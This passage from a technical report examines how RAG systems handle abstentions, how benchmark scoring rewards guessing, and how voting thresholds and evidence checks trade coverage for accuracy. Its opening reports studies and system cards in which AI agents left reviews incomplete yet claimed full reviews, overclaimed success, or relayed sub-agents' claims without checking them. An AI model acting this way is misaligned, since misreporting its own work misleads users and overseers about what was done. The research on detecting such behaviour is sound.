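| Incomplete, but claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that reported a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was unfinished and could arrange another. The agents in the last row missed more than half of the defects and gave their users no such warning. Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose demanding tasks, so the rates are probably lower in easier work.

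In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited sub-agents. Requiring them generally led to more complete reviews. When reviews were still incomplete, each model hid the gap in 83% to 100% of its final reports. The Claude models did this more often with sub-agents than without them.

The companies that make these models have reported similar problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. As Smyth and colleagues note, the card also says that Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Anthropic did find its later model Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed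 a task.

Even an honest report has to omit most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Of the claims, 5.3% stated that the agent had not done something, or about one such claim for every five sessions. This figure may undercount reported failures, because some may have appeared in claims about outcomes. A short report can leave out many successful steps without misleading readers, but leaving out even one failed search can change how they should interpret its conclusion.

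An unreported failure does more damage when another agent continues the work from a written record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin with a simulated client and then told the user it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The paper recommends that progress records contain established results with their evidence and list pending checks separately. In the lawsuit example, the unread register would then stay on the list of pending checks, and a later agent could try to read it again before anyone set the credit rating.

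## How scoring rules favour discarding abstentions

Hiding a system's abstentions deprives users of information but usually doesn't lower the system's benchmark score. Many question-answering benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while an abstention earns 0, so answering never lowers the expected score.

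In the ten-passage calculation, a single answer alongside nine abstentions had about a 13% chance of being right. Returning that answer earns 0.13 points on average, while reporting a failure earns none. Under the same assumptions, about 23 questions in 100 produce this pattern. Answering all of them adds three right answers, which raise the score, and 20 wrong ones, which don't affect it.

### When a wrong answer costs points

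Suppose that a wrong answer costs λ points. The expected score from answering is then

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, so the system should answer only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer carries a one-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. The single answer with a 13% chance is worth returning only if the penalty is below about 0.15 points. With a one-point penalty, answering those 23 questions loses 17 points. Two matching answers and eight abstentions gave a confidence of 84%, which justifies answering at any penalty up to about five points.

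A program that discards abstentions would estimate a 60% chance that the single answer is correct, instead of 13%. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it would answer when it should abstain. With no penalty, as on an ordinary benchmark, it would answer on either estimate, so discarding the abstentions would not change its score.

The next example compares two systems on the same 100 questions.

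| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62 | 58 |
| Wrong answers | 38 | 12 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 62% | 58% |
| Accuracy over answered questions | 62% | 83% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 24 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −52 | 22 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | −280 | −50 |

System A has higher accuracy over all questions because it got four more right than the other system, but it also got 26 more wrong. It stays ahead only if the penalty for an error is less than 4/26, or about 0.15 points. With a penalty of nine points per error, both systems do worse than one that abstains on every question and scores 0.

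### Credit for correct abstentions

A benchmark can also discourage guessing by giving a point for each abstention on an unanswerable question. If q is the probability that the question is unanswerable, abstaining earns q points on average, so the system should answer only if p is greater than q. In the ten-passage calculation, one answer with nine abstentions gives a p of 13% and a q of 83%, so the system should abstain. Two matching answers give a p of 84% and a q of 15%, so it should answer. But if the benchmark has no unanswerable questions, q is always zero and guessing is again the best policy.

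*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives a RAG system one F1 score for its answers and another for its abstentions. Each combines precision (the share of replies of that type that were correct) with recall (the share of questions calling for that type of reply that got a correct one). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores, which is zero if either is zero. A system that always or never abstains therefore scores zero.

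If 20 of the 100 questions were unanswerable and System B abstained on 18 of them, its F1 scores would be 77% for answers and 72% for abstentions, and its overall score would be 75%. System A would score zero overall despite its 62 right answers, which seems too harsh if users value those answers.

Shin and colleagues also train their model to abstain when neither its memory nor the retrieved text contains the answer. In those cases, they rank "I don't know" above even the correct answer, which would be a lucky guess. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) likewise reports separate abstention scores for systems that search and reason in several steps.

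### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Scoring rules may affect the models as well as the programs that combine their answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model is likely to get them wrong if it has seen them only once or never. Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most benchmarks count that admission as a failure. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher under right-or-wrong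 grading.

They also prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer. They call the proof trivial and note that the result also applies to RAG, because the grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

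Kalai and colleagues propose changing ordinary benchmarks so that each question states a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. They think that adding more hallucination tests would not solve the problem, because the many ordinary benchmarks would outweigh them. The penalty formula is the λ rule solved for the penalty. At a threshold of 75%, it gives a penalty of three points, although the paper prints two. Stating the threshold lets a model adjust how readily it answers on each test. If the penalty is hidden, no single level of caution scores best on every test.

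The proof shows which reply earns the most points, but not how strongly benchmark scores shape a model's behaviour. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score a model's replies during training. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model may learn to favour confident, invented answers. If so, new benchmark rules would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

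*PhantomBench* (2026) also links hallucination to training that encourages answers under uncertainty. It tests models on concepts that do not exist, so the questions are known to have no true answer. This is often difficult to prove for other unanswerable questions.

### AA-Omniscience

One benchmark with a penalty for errors is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without documents or search. The main score is

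100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. This is the λ rule with a one-point penalty, so System A would score 24 and System B 46. The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident. Kalai and colleagues would recommend stating the 50% threshold, but the prompt omits it, so a model that interprets "confident" as 90% sure would abstain more often than it should.

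Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get fully right, which implies a score of about −10. That error rate was 64% for Grok 4 and works out at about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. All three developers faced the same popular benchmarks, so differences this large suggest that other training choices also matter.

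Scores have since risen a great deal. On a later leaderboard for the original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of the questions, so it must have been wrong on about 24%, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 73% of the questions it did not get right, a higher share than Claude 4.1 Opus.

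In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with a score of 48. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves 9% unanswered or partly answered.

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score too well. At launch, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues note this flaw but found no model that came close to always abstaining. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

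The benchmark's hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct. It has the same flaw, but more severely, because it does not measure how much a model knows. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on version 1.1, at 4%, but the very small model LFM3-1.7B comes next at 8%, possibly because it abstains on most questions.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. System A would get 6.2 of those 15 points, and System B would get 9.4.

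But this combination can penalise a right answer. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every 100 questions with a right answer, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), because the same number of errors would be a larger share of the replies that are not right. Its overall index would fall by about 0.04 points. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each error avoids this problem.

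### Ten unanswerable questions

Even a few unanswerable questions can change which retrieval system looks best. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports, along with two simplified versions. The full system uses five agents to plan the search, retrieve passages and draft answers, choose among the drafts, write the final answer and check it. Each simplified version makes one search, drafts an answer and rewrites it.

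Khoeurn and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to run every system three times on 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. The baseline retrieved eight passages and called the model once. Its prompt told the model to answer only from those passages, and otherwise to reply that the passages could not confirm the answer. A judge model scored correctness from 0 to 2, and a refusal could earn full credit on an unanswerable question.

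The table shows each system's average score minus the baseline's, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | 90 answerable questions | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents | +0.141 (+0.015 to +0.274) | +0.060 (−0.080 to +0.200) |
| Simplified, vector search | +0.100 (−0.063 to +0.267) | −0.037 (−0.213 to +0.140) |
| Simplified, with graph data | +0.093 (−0.063 to +0.256) | −0.010 (−0.170 to +0.157) |

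On the answerable questions, all three systems scored above the baseline, but only the five-agent system's interval excludes zero. Adding the ten unanswerable questions more than halved the five-agent system's lead and put both simplified versions slightly behind the baseline. None of the intervals in the last column excludes zero, so the full set does not show which system is best.

The share of unanswerable questions therefore has a large effect on the ranking. By these averages, the baseline would overtake the simplified versions once 7% to 9% of the questions were unanswerable, and would overtake the five-agent system at about 17%. These percentages are rough because they depend on only ten unanswerable questions. Khoeurn and colleagues chose the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions for the test and do not present it as typical of what users ask.

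The systems also differed greatly in how often they refused. The table gives the number of clear refusals in each of the three runs.

| System | Of 10 unanswerable | Of 90 answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10, 10, 10 | 18, 19, 18 |
| Five agents | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Five agents, refusal after a failed check | 7, 5, 6 | 11, 9, 7 |
| The same, with extra graph passages | 8, 8, 8 | 7, 8, 6 |

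In the first run, the baseline's false refusal rate was 20%, with an interval of 13% to 29%. The five-agent system instead hedged on seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions. When asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for on-demand buses, it said the figure was not in the reports, then described general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. Scoring this response as either an abstention or an answer misses part of it, because it gave irrelevant figures after warning that the requested one was missing.

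In about half of the baseline's false refusals (8 of 18, 9 of 19 and 8 of 18 in the three runs), the search had retrieved at least one passage that an annotator had marked as evidence. Khoeurn and colleagues blame the strict refusal instruction for these refusals and failed searches for the rest. But answerable questions had an average of 2.4 marked passages, and in each run the baseline had all of a question's marked passages for only one question it refused. Some of the other refusals may have been right given the text the model had.

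The exception was a question comparing commuting times. Both marked passages were among the sources, yet the baseline refused in all three runs.

The five-agent system's lead in correctness also depended on the model and on what the judge saw. With EXAONE 4.0 32B, the system scored 0.118 below the baseline across the questions (−0.283 to +0.047). With Qwen, the difference was −0.010 (−0.157 to +0.130) when the judge saw the final answers without the system's intermediate steps. The system's answers were consistently more complete than the baseline's, by 0.226 points when the judge saw only final answers, but it made at least 3.4 times as many model calls.

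The experiment by Khoeurn and colleagues shows how a test without unanswerable questions can favour systems that always answer. It cannot measure the effect of discarding abstentions, because they describe no step that does this and the systems differ in their searches and prompts as well as in how readily they refuse.

### How studies of discarding scored their systems

The main studies of systems that discard abstentions mostly used tests of that kind. Nautiyal and colleagues scored answers by exact match and by word overlap with a reference answer, and used only questions whose answer was in the document. If every chunk yielded an empty answer, the system scored zero, the same as a wrong answer under exact match. Their test could therefore measure the benefit of finding an answer in another chunk, but not the harm of returning a guess when the document has no answer.

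Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would change how the results look. On Natural Questions, using the first non-empty answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact match for 36% of questions and no answer for 2%, so 62% counted as wrong. The net score is −26, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining on every question. The same calculation gives +25 on TriviaQA. Both scores are probably too low, because exact matching counts some correct answers as wrong when they are worded differently.

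Hwang and colleagues reported the share of questions answered correctly, a measure that gives no credit for abstaining when no source has anything relevant. Their filter test counted abstentions only in individual replies, not in the final answer after voting.

Xiang and colleagues give an abstention zero, like any other reply without the reference answer. They also count replies that give the attacker's answer. Abstaining does better on this count than repeating the planted falsehood, but the count leaves out other wrong answers, such as the "NASA" guess.

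Shen and colleagues also reported the percentage of correct answers. Their tests with several planted documents left out honest documents that lacked the answer, so the tests did not include cases in which discarding abstentions could leave only a planted answer.

The main accuracy figures in these four studies therefore give the final system no credit for correctly reporting that it found no answer. DeclineCraft and MARO include unanswerable questions, but neither compares a system with and without discarding. Researchers could do both by removing every passage that contains the answer to, say, a fifth of the questions, then scoring the same partial answers once with abstentions discarded and once with them counted.

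## Ways to discard abstentions and still report uncertainty

A program can exclude abstentions from the vote and still use them to report uncertainty. In the bridge example, it can count the six abstentions before removing them, which takes almost no extra computation, then use the count to decide whether to answer and what to tell the user. Designs that use more computation also record why each passage gave no answer, or check separately whether the evidence is sufficient.

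### A quorum

With a quorum, the program counts the partial answers that are not abstentions. If there are fewer than the quorum, it returns a fixed message such as "No answer found". Otherwise, it discards the abstentions and votes as usual. This takes no extra model calls. The bridge question has four such answers, which meets a quorum of three, so the system returns 1932. With the same quorum, if nine passages yield abstentions and one yields 1923, the system abstains.

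A quorum can be met even when the answers disagree. In the cyberattack example, four of five passages yielded an answer, but all four answers were different. That question would meet a quorum of three or four, although the answers gave little reason to prefer any one of them.

A quorum also depends heavily on recognising abstentions, because each missed abstention counts as an answer. If a judge misses two of nine abstentions, a question with only one real answer meets a quorum of three.

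A system that falls short of the quorum can try again instead of giving up. *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers technical questions about AI's energy use from 32 documents. It runs the model several times on the same retrieved text, drops blank replies and takes a vote. If a run abstains, the system can retrieve more text and try again. Unnecessary abstentions were its most common error, at 26.8% of failures, and retrying raised the score by a relative 69% when the first search retrieved little text. Dropping blanks and voting over nine runs added only 1.2 points combined.

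In DeclineCraft, models abstained less often on unanswerable questions after repeated retrieval, even though abstaining is the correct response to them. The competition that Yeh and colleagues entered would have done little to discourage this, because avoiding hallucination counted for only 10% of the score.

### A minimum share for the winning answer

The program can require the winning answer to receive a minimum share of all the partial answers, including abstentions. With a threshold of 20%, the answer "1932" passes with three votes out of ten, while an answer with only one vote fails.

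The program has to divide by all ten replies. If it divides by only the replies left after discarding abstentions, 1932 has 75% of the vote and the single answer has 100%, so the weaker case looks stronger.

| Design | Three votes for 1932, one for 1923, six abstentions | One vote for 1923, nine abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Discard abstentions, no further rule | 1932 | 1923 |
| Quorum of three answers | 1932 | No answer found |
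| Winner needs 20% of all replies | 1932 | No answer found |
| Report the counts | 1932 (3 of 10 passages; 1 gave 1923 and 6 gave no answer) | 1923 (1 of 10 passages; 9 gave no answer) |

The assumptions of the earlier ten-passage calculation give the share of questions that the system would answer under each rule.

| Rule | Documents cover the question | No passage contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
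| No further rule | 98% | 65% |
| At least two answers | 90% | 26% |
| At least three answers | 72% | 7% |
| At least two matching answers | 79% | 4% |
| At least three matching answers | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two matching answers is better than a quorum of three in both columns, but the calculation assumes that guesses are random. If the model makes the same guess every time, requiring two matching answers lets through 26% of the questions that no passage can answer, the same as a quorum of two.

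The biggest objection to these rules is that they withhold right answers. If exactly one of the ten passages is relevant and the other assumptions stay the same, the right answer gets two votes only about 7% of the time, when the model happens to guess it from an irrelevant passage. Requiring two matching answers suits a web search, where many pages repeat a fact, but not a long report that states each figure once. For a document of 250 chunks, even a 1% threshold would reject a correct answer that appears in only one chunk.

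*VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how well such a threshold can work when every voter has the evidence. It uses four programs to convert drawings of molecules into a standard notation, discards any output that does not describe a valid molecule, and then counts how many of the four programs agree. The table gives the results for 263 drawings from chemistry journals.

| Rule | Drawings answered | Right among those answered |
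|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 74.5% |
| Two of four must agree | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| Three of four must agree | 52.1% | 98.5% |

The best single program was right on 70.7% of the drawings, so voting alone gained less than four points. Most of the benefit came from letting the system abstain. When only one program supported the chosen answer, that answer was right about 10% of the time, close to the 13% calculated for one answer with nine abstentions.

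Guan and colleagues also explain that the threshold should be a share rather than a fixed count, because a fixed count becomes a looser rule as the number of voters grows. Three matching answers out of four is 75%, but three out of five is only 60%. A fixed count has the same problem in a retrieval system that fetches ten passages for one question and thirty for another.

A threshold can also apply to each item in an answer. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a biomedical system that asks several models the same question. For list questions, it keeps each item that at least half of the models name. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the majority answer and treats a tie as "yes". Abstaining on ties would avoid presenting an even split as a positive answer.

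### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, give a theory of such thresholds. They put the same question to n copies of a model, and the system answers only if at least k copies agree. They describe each question by two numbers between 0 and 1. Deceptiveness, δ, measures how strongly the question draws the model to one particular wrong answer. Bewilderment, η, measures how often the model scatters its replies over other wrong answers. For a single copy,

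P(right answer) = (1 − η)(1 − δ)

P(the tempting wrong answer) = (1 − η)δ

P(any other wrong answer) = η

The theory assumes that the scattered wrong answers never reach the threshold. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that raising the threshold k can never increase coverage, which they call yield, or accuracy over all questions, because a higher threshold only withholds answers. But it can increase accuracy over answered questions, which they call trust.

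For example, if there are three copies and all must agree, then

trust = (1 − δ)³ / ((1 − δ)³ + δ³)

When δ is 0.2, trust is 98.5%. When δ is 0.6, trust falls to 23% because the copies agree on the tempting wrong answer more often than on the right one. Bewilderment (η) cancels out of the trust formula but reduces coverage. With δ at 0.2, the three copies agree on 52% of questions if η is 0 and on 6.5% if η is 0.5.

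According to the theory, a very large group using the loosest threshold is almost certain to be right if δ is below one half and almost certain to be wrong if δ is above it. Bewilderment affects only how many copies the group needs to reach this near-certainty.

The copies in this theory always answer. In a retrieval system, an abstention would have much the same effect as bewilderment, since it leaves fewer votes for both the right answer and the tempting wrong one. Counting abstentions in n therefore makes the threshold harder for either answer to reach, without favouring one over the other.

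Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested thresholds on arithmetic with 50 copies of Llama 3 70B, which had to answer without showing their work. They also had copies of Llama 3 8B extract three facts from each of 500 notes on heart patients. The table gives accuracy on the questions that were answered.

| Task | Loosest threshold | Strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 61% | 88% |
| Arithmetic with several operations | 48% | 65% |
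| Pumping strength of the heart (ejection fraction) | 94% | 98% |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 85% | 94% |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 70% | 93% |

Voting itself did not improve accuracy on the arithmetic problems without written work. On the clinical notes, it raised accuracy by four points for the two valve questions and not at all for ejection fraction. Most of the improvement came from withholding answers, as with the chemical drawings. Even at the strictest threshold, about a third of the answers were wrong on arithmetic with several operations, presumably because many copies made the same mistake.

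These experiments did not involve retrieval. Every copy read the whole clinical note, so agreement measured how consistently the model read one text, not how many separate texts supported the answer.

### Reporting the counts

A system can return an answer and tell the user how many passages supported it. This withholds no answers and requires no extra model calls, but it leaves users to decide whether to trust the answer, and people can react too strongly or too weakly to stated uncertainty.

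The wording needs to include the votes for each answer, because "2 of 10 sources gave an answer" doesn't show whether the two sources agreed. In the ten-passage calculation, two matching answers and eight abstentions justify 84% confidence, but if the two answers differ, the confidence in each is only 13%. "Two of ten sources gave 1932, and eight gave no answer" makes it clear that the two agreed.

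Guan and colleagues' database of molecules records, in a form that other programs can use, which of the four programs supported each entry. Entries with two matching readings go in the lower tier, and those with at least three go in the upper tier. Chemists checked 400 entries and found that 95.8% of those from the lower tier and 99.5% of those from the upper tier were correct. A researcher who needs very clean data can use the upper tier alone.

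Counts can mislead when sources copy one another. Under the same assumptions, three votes for 1932, one for 1923 and six abstentions justify more than 99% confidence in 1932. If the three passages that gave 1932 are copies of one text, they count as only one vote, and the confidence falls to about 20%. A user who reads "3 of 10 passages" cannot tell whether those three are copies.

Partial copying is harder to handle. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates how many independent reports three matching reports from one source are worth. They are worth 3 if they are independent, 1 if they are exact copies, and 1.7 and 1.3 at two levels of dependence in between. A program that can identify which passages share a source could report "three passages from one website". This is more accurate than counting three supporters, though it may undervalue pages whose writers checked the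 fact separately.

Using a language model to combine the answers would not reliably solve this problem. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when nothing in the prompt contradicted a claim, models favoured paraphrased repetition over separate evidence. The paper recommends removing duplicates. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites mixed results for exact repetition, which swayed models as much as several sources did in one experiment but left overall accuracy unchanged in another.

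*Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a way to weight the votes of several runs of a search agent. A run gets more weight if the log of its retrieved documents includes a single document that contains most of the words in its answer. This should reduce the influence of unsupported answers, but not of a false web page that several runs found, because the page contains the words of the false answer.

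Sometimes sources really disagree, and the user needs to see which source gave each answer. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) studied questions from transplant patients, using handbooks from several institutions. The answer could change with the handbook, and better retrieval revealed more disagreement than earlier estimates suggested. A patient is better served by their own hospital's advice than by the majority view of other hospitals, so the system should name the sources as well as count them.

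### Recording why a passage gave no answer

A model may answer "I do not know" because a passage is off the subject, lacks one needed fact or triggers a refusal. Developers can prompt the model to include a short label giving the reason, which adds a few tokens per passage. The program can add labels for server failures and for replies that a filter rejected.

One label should identify passages that suggest the question has no answer. Xie and colleagues used a model to mark whether each retrieved document contained such evidence, for example that the question was flawed or impossible to answer. A program could leave these passages out of the vote but mention them in the final reply. Readers should draw different conclusions from "nine passages did not mention the date" and "one passage states that the date is unknown."

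In the bridge example, labels would separate the safety refusal from the passages on tolls and fireworks, and the program could retry the refused request with a different prompt. Labels would not catch the passage whose date the model missed, because the model would label it as having no date. When models were asked to explain false abstentions on logic questions, they nearly always attributed them to the question, so a program should give more weight to causes it detected itself.

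*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) handles two causes of failure, distracting evidence and missing evidence, at different stages. A small classifier, the Sieve, first checks the question and all the retrieved passages for distracting evidence, such as a passage that contradicts the right answer. If it finds any, the system signals distraction and abstains without calling the larger language model, the Sage. Otherwise the Sage either answers or gives a separate signal for missing evidence.

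The system can search again if evidence is missing. When some of the evidence is distracting, it can remove one passage at a time, run the Sieve on the remaining passages, and answer from a set that passes. This filtering raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7% on 113 questions that the Sieve had flagged in a dataset based on Google results.

On 491 medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for a model trained to abstain in a single step. The system answered 86.2% of the 116 questions it should have answered, compared with 91.4% for the single-step model. Based on the published rates, it got about 46 of them right, compared with 54 for the single-step model.

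However, the scoring favours this approach. Won and colleagues counted abstaining as correct in the 216 of 491 cases where the passages contained both the right answer and distracting evidence. If three passages gave 1932 and one gave a false opening date, the Sieve should reject the whole set, whereas a vote would return 1932. Won and colleagues also created most of the distracting passages artificially, so the Sieve may do less well on real ones.

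It is also useful to distinguish cases where the user can supply the missing information. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a model to choose between answering, asking a question and abstaining. Suppose a user asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay, and a passage says that employees qualify after two years. The system should ask how long the user has worked for their employer. If a program read this passage alone, answered "I do not know" and discarded that answer, it would also lose the two-year rule.

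Baidya's system labels each abstention by whether the documents lack the topic entirely or cover it but lack the needed fact. The trained model abstained on 58.1% of the questions that called for it, compared with 13.3% for an untrained model with a set of rules. The gain over plain retrieval is less clear, because the paper gives plain retrieval's rate as 26.0% in one place and 9% in another, and the trained model had a different test set.

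The trained model still did not always distinguish information about a question's topic from information that answers the question. For a question about Iceland's GDP, the stored information covered only the country's location and nickname, but the model classified the question as answerable, and the system output a made-up figure.

### A separate check of the evidence

The program can also check whether the evidence is good enough before it returns an answer. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check for tax documents, similar to the one in the clinical system Almanac. The system abstains if even the best-matching passage has a low similarity score. This needs no extra model call, but it can accept a passage that is on topic even if it lacks the needed fact.

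*SURE-RAG* (2026) defines a stricter test that takes the question, the answer and all the passages together. It labels the answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported, and the system returns only supported answers. In the nine-abstention case, a good check would reject 1923 because the passage gives that year for the start of construction. Such a check could also accept a single answer that a passage clearly states, which a rule requiring two matching answers would reject.

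Such checks are sometimes wrong. *S2G-RAG* (2026) reports that, on HotpotQA, its judge accepted 6.44% of cases with insufficient evidence and rejected 31.60% of cases with sufficient evidence. If 80 of 100 questions had enough evidence, a system using this judge would answer about 55 of those 80 and about one of the other 20. S2G-RAG searches again after a rejection, which should recover some of the lost answers.

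A yes-or-no judge also gives the designer no threshold to adjust. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna as the judge, with a published prompt for judging whether the text is sufficient. Depending on the dataset, the judge gave both members the same verdict in 26% to 57% of pairs, so the verdicts could not show which member of those pairs had better evidence. The test also required one model call for each of 74,841 records.

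The designs so far check only the documents. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, which also checks the model's memory. SABER has the model answer once from memory and once from the retrieved text. Two small predictors then use the model's internal activations to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If both estimates fall below 0.5, SABER returns "I don't know". Otherwise, it returns the answer with the higher estimate.

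With Llama 3.1 8B, SABER answered 65.0% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The best prompting-based system answered 59.8% and got 28.8% of those wrong. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, SABER scored 43.9 and the prompting-based system scored 25.4.

SABER takes more computation than counting votes because it samples three chains of reasoning for each of the two answers and has the model evaluate each one. It also needs the model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide, and labelled examples to train the predictors. Zhu and colleagues built a set of about 69,000 question-and-text pairs for each model.

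### Agreement among the remaining answers

A system that discards abstentions can judge an answer by how well the remaining replies agree only if at least two remain, because a single reply always agrees with itself. In tests by Nautiyal and colleagues with the extractive reader, only one reply remained for roughly a third of the questions.

Researchers often evaluate a confidence signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A signal that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and a useless signal has 0.5.

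*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured agreement in a medical system that works more like a debate than a vote over passages. The system samples eight answers from one model. If they differ, it retrieves evidence about the disagreement, shows the model the earlier answers and samples eight more. It stops when all eight answers agree or after eight rounds.

On the medical exam questions of MedQA, the final level of agreement with Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.512, almost no better than chance, compared with 0.677 for agreement in the first round. The final figure is low mainly because the system stops when all eight answers agree, so nearly every question ends with the same score. The prompt also encourages the model to converge. Discarding abstentions can have a similar effect, because the remaining answers may look unanimous.

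First-round agreement is also an imperfect sign of correctness. All eight first answers agreed on 59% of the MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues challenged unanimous answers with retrieved counter-evidence. Across three exam sets, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds on MedQA, compared with 72 seconds to produce the answers.

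Agreement is more informative when the voters use different evidence or make different mistakes. Soudani and colleagues studied systems that search and reason in several steps. After getting an answer, the researchers produced new runs by changing a search query, having the model question its earlier findings, or having it check the answer again. The confidence score was the share of these runs that reached the original answer.

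| Agreement between | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Eight samples, final round | Medical exams | 0.512 |
| Eight samples, first round | Medical exams | 0.677 |
| Repeated runs of one search system | Questions answered by search | 0.743 |
| Runs with altered searches and reasoning | Questions answered by search | 0.820 |
| Four different recognition programs | Chemical drawings | 0.916 |

The tasks differ too much to compare all five rows directly, but the two search results can be compared because they come from the same systems and questions. The altered runs retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for plain repetition, which probably explains part of the gain.

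Agreement between separate passages could therefore replace part of the information in the abstentions, if the passages have different origins and the model isn't repeating an error from memory. But the program already has the abstention count, and using it together with agreement is better than using either alone.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold that works for one collection may fail for another, because collections differ in how many passages normally contain an answer and in how often the model abstains on irrelevant text. A designer can choose each threshold by testing the system on questions with known answers, including some that the collection cannot answer.

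The evidence on how well thresholds transfer is mixed. Guan and colleagues applied the rule that three of four programs must agree, unchanged, to three further sets of drawings. Accuracy among the accepted answers carried over well, at 95.8% to 99.2%. Coverage varied far more, from 76.3% to 95.0%, compared with about 52% on the original set, so a designer could not have predicted how many questions the system would answer.

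SABER's score changed by less than one percentage point when Zhu and colleagues moved the threshold between 0.40 and 0.55, and the default of 0.5 worked for all four models. This suggests that the threshold needs little tuning on familiar data. It doesn't show that the predictors would work on a new collection, because they were trained on the same five datasets that supplied the test questions.

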